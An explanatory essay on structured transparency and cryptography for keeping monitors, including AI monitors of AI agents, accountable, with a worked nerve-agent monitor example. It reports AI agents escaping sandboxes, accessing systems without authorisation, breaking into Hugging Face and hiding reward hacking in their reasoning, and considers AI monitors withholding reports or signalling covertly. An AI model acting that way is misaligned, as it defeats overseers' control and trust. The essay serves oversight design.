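# Structured transparency and cryptographic tools for keeping monitoring systems accountable

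## The monitor, its mandate and the ways it can exceed it

A monitoring system inspects data or behaviour and reports what it finds. Banks use such systems to detect money laundering in payments, e-mail providers use them to detect spam, and AI companies use them to check the work of their own AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions, such as running code, with little human direction. Every such system gives somebody information about others that can be used for purposes beyond the one that justified collecting it.

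In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues gave the name "structured transparency" to the aim of allowing the wanted use of information and blocking other uses. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a predetermined rule about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. The aim is as old as the secret ballot, one of their examples. Another is the bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. Many of the newer tools for achieving this aim come from cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving facts about it.

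### Who takes part

The monitor is the human-run or AI-run system that inspects data or behaviour. It acts on the authority of a principal and answers to that principal. The operator runs the machines and software the monitor works on. The watched party is the person, organisation or AI system whose data or behaviour the monitor inspects. The monitor's mandate is what the principal has authorised: what to look for, in which data, for how long and with what consequences. The auditor checks whether the monitor kept to its mandate.

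One body often fills several of these roles. An AI company that monitors its own agents, for example, is both principal and operator. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the roles are divided among more bodies when online photographs are scanned for child sexual abuse material. The service provider picks an algorithm that reduces each image to a short fingerprint. A curator, in the United States the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, supplies the fingerprints of known illegal images. The provider compares the two sets, human reviewers may look at the matches, and confirmed ones may go to the police. The curator runs none of the scanning machines, but it holds a good part of the principal's power because it writes the list of targets.

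The auditor's role is the hardest to fill well. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may examine model checkpoints, source code, training data and the company's monitoring systems as each assessment requires. One of them, the evaluation group METR, will assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Critics found these arrangements insufficient. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that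 it expects to deepen the assessments.

Giving an overseer full access would solve Von Arx's problem, but it would also add another party that could misuse that access, and one better informed than the party it oversees. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Much of the cryptography in this field exists to let an auditor check a monitor without seeing what the monitor saw.

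### A monitor for nerve agents

Suppose a public authority for chemical weapons sets up an AI monitor on a large cloud service, where people hold 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot. The monitor reads all of them and may report only those that help with making nerve agents. The authority is the principal, the cloud company is the operator, the users are the watched party, and an outside inspectorate is the auditor. A usable mandate has to settle at least six matters.

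| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target | Conversations that give practical help with making a nerve agent; history, medicine and arms-control law do not count |
| Data | The text of conversations on this one service; no account names, payment records or stored files |
| Method | One fixed model with one fixed written instruction, giving a yes or no for each conversation |
| Duration | Twelve months, after which the authority must renew the mandate or let it lapse |
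| Retention | Nothing from a conversation with the answer "no"; 90 days for the rest |
| Permitted consequences | Two trained officials read the report; the monitor may not close accounts or alert the police by itself |

Older surveillance tools have such limits built into the hardware or the law. Abelson and colleagues mention the speed camera, which detects only speeding vehicles at one spot. They want any scanning system to have limits on what it scans (topic and format), where it scans, and who sets the targets and receives the alerts. AI Prospects' *Security without Dystopia* adds a "query budget", a cap on how many questions anyone may put to the system. In the example, a cap of 200 reports a day would similarly limit the monitor, because if someone quietly switched it to a more common topic, the reports would reach the cap at once.

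The row on consequences matters because even a very good classifier can produce mostly false reports. If 10 of the day's conversations really do give such help, and the monitor catches all 10 but wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 100,000, it still produces about 100 false reports a day. Ten out of every eleven reports then concern someone who did nothing wrong. That rate is acceptable if a flag leads to a careful reading, but not if it leads to an arrest. The row on targets has a different weakness, since "practical help" takes judgement to apply and nobody can turn it into an exact test.

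### Four ways past the mandate

A monitor may see more than it needs. Some of this excess is unavoidable, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and the monitor has to read all that to learn that it is irrelevant. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Their everyday example is a doorman who checks a driver's licence for the holder's age and also sees everything else on the card. The mandate permits this unavoidable reading, but not opening users' stored files for context or leaving a copy of the day's conversations on the operator's disks. Whoever receives a copy usually faces no further technical barrier to misusing it, only legal or social penalties afterwards.

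A monitor may also search the same data for things outside its mandate. China required a filter called Green Dam on all new personal computers from 2009 and advertised it as protection against pornography. Abelson and colleagues recount that it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Adding a target to a list-based scanner means adding entries to its list, while a language model needs only a few words of its instruction changed. Outsiders will struggle to notice either change, particularly when the list has to stay secret, as it does for abuse images. Even the list's curator can miss a new target, because an attacker can alter an image that belongs on the list so that its fingerprint also matches, say, a photograph of the Tiananmen protests.

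The answers may lead to unauthorised action even if the monitor reads nothing extra and is asked no new question. For example, the authority might pass the names of wrongly flagged chemistry students to an immigration office, although the monitor had worked as designed until then. Abelson and colleagues worry that alerts from scanners for nude images could reach a controlling partner, or the parents of a gay teenager who has not come out. They also point out that people already send illegal images to journalists and then report the journalists, which is a good reason to treat a report as a lead rather than a finding.

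The mandate itself may also grow, so that the monitor does more without breaking any rule. The push to scan private devices began with images of child abuse, and the European Union had added terrorism and organised crime by the time Abelson and colleagues wrote. They predicted, "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They were arguing against a specific proposal, and their prediction is more a judgement about politics than a result in computer security, but it fits Green Dam and other cases. Still, an expansion (any change that lets the monitor see, ask, keep or do more than before) can be right. AI Prospects' sketch of a domestic threat detector deliberately includes one: substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks broader data, much as a subpoena would. A ban on all expansion would rule that out, so designers have to decide who must agree to an expansion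 and how visible that agreement must be.

### Who does the exceeding

Any of these can happen through the operator, the principal or an AI monitor acting on its own, and a tool that stops one of the three may not stop the others.

Misuse by the operator includes misuse by an employee, such as looking up a former partner's conversations, and by an intruder who has taken over the employee's account. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a chat service popular with drug dealers, by compromising the server that sent out its software updates and using it to send users a modified version of the app. A criminal with access to that server could have done the same.

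Misuse by the principal is harder to prevent, since the principal has authority to give orders. Suppose the monitor works only on encrypted text inside sealed hardware, so the cloud company's staff can read nothing. The authority can still order a new instruction for the monitor, and the sealed hardware will carry it out just as privately. Restraining a principal requires someone else who can veto its orders or is at least certain to find out about them.

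Abelson and colleagues' 2021 list of threats covers authorised parties, unauthorised parties and people close to the victim, but not an AI monitor that departs from its own mandate. Such a monitor might misread its instruction, flag what it disapproves of, or withhold a report it should make. The evidence for deliberate departures is indirect so far. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes agents that bypassed security restrictions in OpenAI's research environments and accessed systems without authorisation. OpenAI also observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their reward while hiding this in their written reasoning. These agents were the ones being monitored, and the article describes no monitor behaving this way. But OpenAI's reviewers and investigators are also AI models, so there is reason to worry that they could do the same.

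### What changes when the monitor is an AI

The cost of labour used to limit how much a monitor could read. At two minutes each, 10 million conversations would take people about 333,000 hours to read, a day's work for some 42,000 clerks. Facebook had 15,000 human moderators when Abelson and colleagues wrote. As reading becomes cheap, the mandate has to set the limits instead.

AI companies already monitor at least their own agents on this scale. OpenAI described its system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, AI monitors watch every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. They also cover all internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This coverage is recent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which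 hosts AI models, in an episode that began in evaluations where OpenAI had no such monitors switched on.

Automated monitoring still costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that classifiers checking a model's output in real time can raise the cost of running it by over 20%. People must also review the flags, and in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of them report burnout. Automation reduces how much people have to read, but human judgement remains scarce, which creates steady pressure to let the monitor act without it.

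An automated monitor also has no clerk who can refuse an order. If 42,000 people were ordered to start flagging trade unionists, some would object and the order would probably reach a newspaper, whereas one person with the right password can change a model's instructions. But relying on people creates a security risk. Edward Snowden could leak thousands of secret files from the US National Security Agency because the agency had trusted him with its technical security. Abelson and colleagues conclude from cases like his that designers should keep people out of the critical parts of a system as far as possible. Removing clerks eliminates one source of leaks, but it also removes people who might refuse an order on grounds of conscience, so the design needs another check in their place.

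Nobody can fully inspect the monitor's judgement either. A clerk can at least answer questions about a decision, and anyone with access can inspect a list of fingerprints, but nobody can tell what a trained model will flag by reading the numbers that make it up. OpenAI's procedure reflects this. Its first layer consists of probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The company is still assessing whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it passes a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag to the next layer. This sample gives an estimate of how often the probes miss something the next layer can recognise, but it cannot rule out a rare failure or one that both layers share.

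### Preventing and detecting

A safeguard can prevent a violation or reveal it afterwards. Software in copiers that blocks the copying of banknotes is an example of prevention. The interfaces through which police tap mobile phones do some of both, because they support only a limited number of taps and auditors can later check how the police used them.

Prevention is most valuable against harms that nobody can undo, such as a person reading a conversation they were not permitted to read. Designers must, however, know in advance what to forbid. Detection copes better with violations they did not foresee, but it works only if the culprit cannot edit the record, someone reviews it, and the culprit faces consequences.

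Fast detection blurs the line between detecting harm and preventing it. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July incident through its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. An alert that early could have prevented the worst of the incident. Diario TI adds that this was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. A live case from September is better evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured name-lookup service. The monitors did not prevent this, but they flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

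### Four cryptographic building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" with a capital into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. An inspectorate that keeps the hash of the monitor's instruction can therefore tell later whether anyone has changed even a comma. Image scanning uses a different kind of fingerprint, the perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values so that a resized copy still matches. This makes perceptual hashes weaker. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz showing that the values from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's version, can be decoded into a small grey thumbnail in which a face is sometimes recognisable.

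A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden item, so that its owner can reveal it later but cannot change it. A bare hash would hide too little. If the target is either "nerve agents" or "protests", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one fits. The authority therefore picks a long random number r, joins it to the instruction m and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". In January outsiders learn nothing useful from c, because they cannot guess r. In June the authority hands r and m to the inspectorate, which recomputes the hash and compares. A different instruction would give a different value. The match proves that the authority had fixed this instruction by January; whether the monitor actually ran on it is a separate matter.

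Public-key encryption uses two keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message. To work out the 7, an outsider has to split 33 into 3 × 11. This is easy for 33, but no known method can do it on ordinary computers for the numbers used in practice, which have 600 digits or more. Real systems also mix in randomness, because otherwise an eavesdropper could encrypt likely messages and compare the results. If the nerve-agent monitor encrypts each report with the officials' public key, the cloud company's staff can pass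 reports along without being able to read them.

A digital signature uses the same keys in the opposite order. Suppose the hash of the authority's mandate is 5. The authority, which alone holds the private key, 7, computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 33. An altered mandate would have a different hash and fail the check (with numbers this small, unlike real ones, it might pass by luck). A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact text, provided that nobody has stolen the key. An inspectorate can use it to detect a forged mandate months later. If the monitor's software refuses every instruction without a valid signature, the cloud company's staff cannot issue their own instructions unless they can replace that software.

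## Structured transparency and its five components

Hashes, commitments, encryption and signatures each protect a single item, such as an instruction or a report. But a monitor handles information along a path, from the user who types a message to the official who reads a report about it, and someone can misuse the information at any point. Trask and colleagues call this path an information flow. Structured transparency means enforcing a predetermined rule along the entire flow.

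How well a system does this depends on the rule someone has chosen for it. For example, a version of Green Dam that revealed information only to the authorities would enforce its owner's rule very well.

### Copying, bundling and recursive oversight

Once someone has a copy of information, its source can do little to control it. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a dataset for research on tracking people across several cameras. Its owners withdrew it after a controversy over using ordinary people's faces without permission, but copies stayed online and researchers kept publishing papers that used it. Encryption does not remove this copy problem. *The limits of cryptographic privacy* (Narula, 2025) points out that the recipient of an encrypted, self-deleting message can still take a screenshot. Trask and colleagues accept that no tool will ever truly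 solve the problem. They propose handing over fewer copies, for example by letting a researcher query a hospital's data and receive only the answer.

The bundling problem arises partly because people often have to reveal extra facts to make the relevant one believable. A doorman checking ages needs only a date of birth, but he will not accept one cut out of a driving licence. He needs the photograph to know that the card belongs to the person in front of him, and the rest of the card to know that it is genuine.

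A bomb-sniffing dog avoids most of this because its handler learns only whether it reacted. Retraining it to look for cash instead would take weeks. The dog is harder to audit, though, because a traveller cannot tell whether it reacted to explosives or to a gesture from its handler.

An outside overseer could watch the handler, or whoever holds the copied data, but then the overseer needs oversight too, which is called the recursive oversight problem. A tax auditor, for instance, has to read a firm's payments to find the fraudulent ones, and could misuse what they reveal. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an "edit problem", in which whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. An AI company could deploy a different version of a model from the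 one its auditors approved.

### Five things to control

Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal service does when it carries a sealed envelope. Output privacy limits what the recipient of a result can work out about the inputs. Suppose Anna and Ben use an encrypted protocol to compute their average salary without showing each other their own figures. They have input privacy, but if the average is 3,500 and Anna earns 3,000, she can work out that Ben earns 4,000, so they have no output privacy. A census has output privacy without input privacy, because its staff read every form but the published national totals reveal almost nothing about any one household.

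Input verification lets people check what went into the flow, such as whether a document comes from the claimed source or a count includes every vote. It often conflicts with input privacy. A driving licence proves that its holder is over 18 but also reveals their address, and a handwritten note reading "I am over 18" would keep the address private but prove nothing. Cryptographic credentials can remove the conflict by proving only that the holder is over 18.

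Output verification concerns how the inputs were processed. If a bank signs its payment records, a firm that searches them for money laundering knows they are genuine, but the bank still cannot tell whether the firm ran only the agreed search or also looked for donations to a political party. If the firm could prove which search it ran but the records were unsigned, the bank could trust the search, but the firm might have run it on fake payments.

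Flow governance exists when everyone with a legitimate interest in the information has a guarantee that it will be used only as intended. This depends largely on who can change the rules. If a cloud company proves every night that its monitor followed the current instruction, but one manager can rewrite that instruction every morning, the company has perfect output verification but no flow governance. Requiring five officials to sign every new instruction also provides no guarantee if nobody can tell whether the machines run the signed version.

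Trask and colleagues illustrate the five components with a letter. The envelope gives input privacy, and leaving out sensitive matters gives output privacy. The signature and the wax seal give input and output verification, and a safe whose combination only the recipient knows gives flow governance. The safe is the weakest part of the analogy because it puts one person in control. Another of their examples, a deposit box that opens only with several keys, better fits their definition of flow governance.

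### The nerve-agent monitor, component by component

The nerve-agent monitor needs all five components. It belongs to the most demanding type of flow that Trask and colleagues describe, in which the party gathering the results wants to learn something for itself rather than compute something for the data's owner.

| Component | What it demands here | Tool that could supply it | What goes wrong without it |
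|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The monitor processes every conversation, but no employee can read the ones it does not flag | A secure enclave (part of a processor that shields its contents even from the machine's owner) or computation on encrypted data | Staff look up a former partner's conversations |
| Output privacy | Reports and statistics reveal nothing about unflagged conversations | Fixed yes-or-no answers, a cap on reports, random noise in published statistics | Someone compares weekly counts for a small town and works out who triggered an alert |
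| Input verification | The monitor receives every real conversation, unaltered, and no invented ones | Digital signatures from users' devices; a tamper-evident log, in which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed | The operator hides a favoured customer's conversations or plants a false one |
| Output verification | The inspectorate can confirm that the approved model and instruction produced every answer | Remote attestation (the hardware's signed report of which program is running) or a zero-knowledge proof (which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement) | The monitor also searches for plans to protest, and no outsider notices |
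| Flow governance | No single body can change the target, the data or the retention period | A threshold scheme, which divides a key so that, say, three of five holders must cooperate | The authority adds drug dealing to the target on its own |

Even with all five components in place, the two officials would read about 100 innocent conversations a day, because the mandate lets them read whatever the monitor flags. The tools can enforce the mandate but cannot make the classifier more accurate.

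Hall and colleagues checked a small working system against the same five components. One party held private images of handwritten digits, the other held a private model that could recognise them, and encryption let them produce a prediction together. Output verification was the weak point because the owner of the images had to rely on the authority that had vouched for the model's owner. The team conceded that this was not fine-grained trust.

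### Where the rule comes from

A designer can satisfy all five components and still build something harmful. Trask and colleagues give the example of someone who trains an algorithm on people's online activity, keeps the data perfectly encrypted, and uses the results to manipulate those people. They distinguish the ends of an information flow from the means of enforcing it. They say their paper covers only the means, since communities with different values will disagree about the ends. Their framework leaves open whom an information flow should be ideal for.

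To define the ends, they point to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She holds that people care less about keeping information secret than about having it flow appropriately. As Hall and colleagues explain the theory, a flow has a sender, a recipient and a person whom the information is about, and it takes place in a social context with its own roles, norms and purposes. The norms of medicine allow a doctor to pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Norms can change, and a new flow that breaks an old norm may be justified if it serves the purposes and values of its context.

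The nerve-agent monitor has trouble passing that test, because people use a chatbot to get help with their work or their worries, and a weapons authority reading along does little for that purpose. The case for the monitor rests on public safety, which comes from outside the context, so somebody has to weigh it against the purpose of the people using the chatbot. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* argues that only democratic contest can do this weighing, and that a society which leaves the matter to administrative habit has abdicated the choice.

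Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026) object in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* that contextual integrity also provides little information about what happens after an inappropriate flow. They collected 257 incidents from American, British and Australian news reports of 2024, leaving out hacks and software faults, so the systems had worked as intended. In an earlier case they cite, a media organisation bought app data from a broker, matched it to a priest's phone and found that he had visited gay bars, and he resigned. They conclude that privacy technology that enables a function also permits its inherent harms, and that the parties best placed to prevent those harms had the least incentive to do so. Because they looked only for incidents that ended in harm, their sample cannot show how often privacy technology succeeds, but it does suggest that better data protection would not have been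 enough to prevent the harm in many of these cases.

Murphy and Shrishak (2026) argue in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Apple's abandoned plan to detect child abuse images in users' photo uploads enhanced privacy by its own specifications but did not account for states that might turn it against political opponents. They blame a habit of treating privacy as only confidentiality and of treating powerful platforms and states as trusted parties. Flow governance addresses part of this criticism because it covers who may alter the list of targets. It does not address the objection by De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, in *PETs and AI*, that technical protection of data cannot help when the system's purpose is to invade privacy. They call using such protection as a respectable front "privacy washing".

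### Drexler's case for security without general surveillance

Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", is more hopeful. In his essay for AI Prospects, he argues that societies need not choose between invasive surveillance and vulnerability, as is commonly assumed, because a monitoring system can keep its data hidden from whoever runs it. In his sketch, AI systems inside a secure boundary read rich sources and follow any clue, but can report only specific identifiers of a threat. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case. Time windows can seal old records, or withhold tactically sensitive facts until overseers review them later. Drexler believes such a design could reliably rule out mass surveillance.

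The answer depends on whether reading by a machine counts as surveillance. Drexler sees the danger in what leaves the boundary and in the power this gives people. Murphy and Shrishak include freedom from domination among the values privacy protects. On that view, people lose some of that freedom when all their messages pass through a machine that officials could redirect, even if no official ever does.

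Drexler also draws on arms control as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limited inspections of missile sites and let satellites see into their silos, while keeping other secrets. But each state could inspect the other and stop cooperating if the other cheated. A citizen under domestic monitoring can do neither, so the precedent supports agreements between states better than it supports domestic monitoring. Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust as problems that grow with the size of the system.

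### Can an auditor check what it cannot see?

Bluemke and colleagues applied the framework to AI governance. They describe how outside researchers could test a company's model without getting a copy of it, and how customers could confirm that they are using the version auditors approved. A developer could check the quality of a therapy chatbot's answers without learning anything about any particular user. Several organisations could share control of one model, and competing regulators could test each new version quickly. They want open standards so that no single company owns the infrastructure used for oversight. They write that combining output verification with input privacy "can overcome the recursive oversight problem", although in the same passage they also speak of only reducing it.

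The stronger claim holds for access to data. The inspectorate would have no secrets to leak, because it could confirm, without reading any messages, that the approved instruction ran on every conversation and that the monitor never sent more than 200 reports in a day.

Someone still decides which checks the inspectorate may run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. In one, researchers examined in 2023 whether the French video platform Dailymotion gave extra prominence to highly suggestive videos. They developed their code on mock data, never saw the real data, and found no disproportionate amplification. Dailymotion supplied the data and approved both the research question and the code.

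In the second trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran an evaluation inside a secure enclave in under two hours. The design hid the institute's questions from Anthropic and the model from the institute, and either side could veto any computation. The trial was a rehearsal that used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. Such a veto protects a company from a prying auditor, but it also lets the company refuse an awkward test. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that require model owners to accept important research.

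An evaluator's independence also depends on who controls the machines. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. In one 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows it running a model. The sample is small, but the inspectorate would face the same difficulty if it ran its checks on the cloud company's machines, on terms the company could withdraw.

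Some questions also require an auditor to look at the data itself. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) distinguishes following a rule from deciding wisely, and a zero-knowledge proof can demonstrate only the first. To judge whether flagged conversations gave "practical help" with a nerve agent, the inspectorate has to read some of them. If it reads 50 a year, the recursive oversight problem returns for those 50, because someone has to oversee how the inspectorate handles them.

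The same problem arises with the rules. If three of five key-holders must approve a new target, the authority cannot add one alone, but whoever appoints the key-holders can replace the reluctant ones. Outsiders can at least follow a handful of appointments more easily than the handling of 10 million conversations a day, but they also need some power to respond. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) treats an answer as insufficient unless it lets its recipient do what the transparency was for. By that standard, it would not be enough for an inspectorate to discover an unauthorised target if it could not have the target removed.

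## How much a series of narrow answers reveals

The nerve-agent monitor may give only a yes or no about each conversation. One answer reveals very little, which is why designers of monitoring systems favour narrow questions. But someone who can keep asking narrow questions about the same data can eventually learn almost anything in it.

### Twenty-four questions

Suppose the monitor has flagged one of 10 million conversations without revealing which, and officials may ask yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it was in Spanish, began before noon or mentions a child. If each answer rules out half of the remaining conversations, 24 answers are enough to single out the flagged one. They can come out in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different ways, whereas 23 answers allow only 8,388,608. Anyone who holds the service's records of times, languages and places can then match the answers to an account.

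Real questions rarely split the candidates evenly, so the officials would usually need more than 24. They would need fewer if they already knew something about the user. For example, if they knew that the user was one of a firm's 1,000 employees, ten questions would be enough, provided each split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible.

Information theory measures how much an answer reveals in bits. An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both outcomes are equally likely. The nerve-agent monitor flags about 110 of the day's 10 million conversations, so each "yes" carries about 16.5 bits and each "no" almost none. Together, the day's answers carry about 2,000 bits. If someone switched the monitor to a question to which half of all conversations give a "yes", the day's answers would carry 10 million bits.

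### Subtracting one total from another

Many systems answer only with totals over large groups, but two permitted totals can still reveal information about one person. Suppose a university has 5,000 users, and the authority releases counts only for groups of at least 1,000. Someone asks how many of the university's users had a flagged conversation this year and gets the answer 38. They then ask for the same count without toxicology professors and get 37. The university has only one toxicology professor, so the two answers reveal that she was flagged. This is called a differencing attack, and the same leak can happen unintentionally. If the authority publishes the university's total every week and only one person leaves in a given week, the change in the total can reveal whether that person was flagged.

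Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a similar example from the company's research tool, which withholds small categories. If a report on 100 conversations puts 70% at "low" frustration and 29% at "medium", the remaining conversation must have been "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, group or organisation. That is reasonable as long as nobody can tell whose conversation it was.

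Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that making each total slightly wrong is not enough to protect individuals' data. They modelled a database as n secret bits, one per person, and let the questioner pick any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. An efficient algorithm can recover nearly all the bits from answers about random groups if every answer is off by much less than √n. The number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than n.

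To see why, take 10,000 people, about half of whom have a 1, and answers that are accurate to within 3. If a guess at the whole database is wrong about 1,000 people, its errors only partly cancel out on a random group, so the guessed total typically misses the true one by about 16. For at least two groups in three, it misses by more than 6, which is enough to contradict the published answer. After 10,000 questions, the answers have ruled out practically every guess that is wrong about 1,000 or more people. Any guess that fits all the answers is therefore correct for at least 90% of people, compared with about half for coin flips. A program could easily ask that many questions, though a person would not.

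The result applies only when the questioner is free to choose the groups, the data stay the same, and the errors stay well below √n, which is 100 in this example. It does not rule out publishing twenty fixed statistics a year. Larger errors can defeat this attack, and an error of a few hundred may not matter in a survey of millions. But if the questioner could ask about every possible group, even errors far above √n would not protect the data.

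### Differential privacy and its budget

According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2006. Trask and colleagues name it as the chief technical tool for output privacy. It applies to a randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and produces an answer. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set E of possible answers,

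Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

In other words, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε achieves this with δ = 0. At ε = 0.1 the published count is off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in twenty. The counts of 38 and 37 might come out as 45 and 29, and subtracting them would reveal little about the professor.

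The formula also limits how much an observer can learn about whether someone's record is in the data, even if the observer knows every other record. With δ = 0, the observer's odds can rise by at most a factor of e^ε:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Belief that starts at 1% can reach | Belief that starts at 50% can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
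| 4 | 54.6 | 36% | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

Under a rule called basic composition, the ε values of several answers about the same data add up, and so do their δ values. A hundred queries at ε = 0.1 therefore total ε = 10. One such answer can barely shift an observer's belief, but a hundred could, in the worst case, turn a faint suspicion into near certainty. A privacy budget sets the maximum total in advance, and the system stops answering once the queries reach it. To stay within a total of 0.1, the system would have to answer each of the hundred queries at ε = 0.001, with an average error of 1,000.

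The sum is an upper limit, and the actual leak may be much smaller. If all hundred queries are for the same count, an observer who started at 50% and used the answers optimally would guess right only about 69% of the time. A tighter rule, advanced composition, lowers the total from 10 to about 5.9 if one accepts a δ of 1 in 100,000. Privacy losses from questions about separate groups do not add up, so an office can publish a count for each town at ε = 0.1 and the total stays at 0.1, provided each record belongs to only one town.

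### When the monitor must name someone

Differential privacy works well for statistics because a good statistic hardly depends on any one person, but a report that names an offender has to depend on that person. Suppose a monitor with ε = 0.1 flags a user with 90% probability if she asks for help with a nerve agent. Replacing her conversation with a harmless one means removing one record and adding another, so the factor e^0.1 applies twice. The monitor must then flag her with at least 74% probability even if she only asked for a recipe.

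To bring that false-alarm rate down to one in 100,000, ε would have to be at least 5.7. No algorithm can avoid this, because identifying her is a disclosure that the definition of differential privacy limits. The authority could still use differential privacy for the statistics it publishes about the monitor, but it needs other limits for the reports.

One safeguard is a cap on queries. If officials may ask only ten yes-or-no questions about a day's conversations, the answers can divide 10 million conversations into at most 1,024 groups, with nearly 10,000 in each on average. The cap has to cover all officials together, because otherwise five of them could pool fifty answers. It also must not reset each day if the previous day's data are still stored.

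Another is the cap of 200 reports a day, which limits how much information is revealed as well as how many people are exposed. Each day's choice of which conversations to report carries at most about 3,400 bits, whatever question the monitor is actually answering.

The size of each report needs a cap as well. A number that identifies one conversation among 10 million takes 24 bits. If the monitor may add a written explanation of 600 characters, each report can carry another 4,800 bits, and 200 reports can carry another 960,000. A fixed form with a few boxes to tick would remove most of that extra capacity. These caps work even if nobody can read the model that computes the answers, and they also limit what a monitor could deliberately signal through its reports.

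However, caps count all bits equally. A single bit can reveal whether a named official spoke to a journalist, while thousands of bits about the languages people use may harm nobody. Caps therefore supplement a fixed target and cannot replace it.

### Clio and its leaks

AI companies face a milder version of this problem when they try to find patterns in millions of private chatbot conversations, usually without naming anyone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts see only the clusters. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

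Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises conversations leaves out private details, the system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, the model that describes the remaining clusters also leaves out private details, and an auditing model removes any description that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 conversations. They did not claim a formal guarantee, because differential privacy is hard to apply to free text.

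Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. Yet Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and that Anthropic then banned those accounts. A statistical tool can thus show investigators where to look, but they need another power to identify an account, and the mandate has to limit that power separately.

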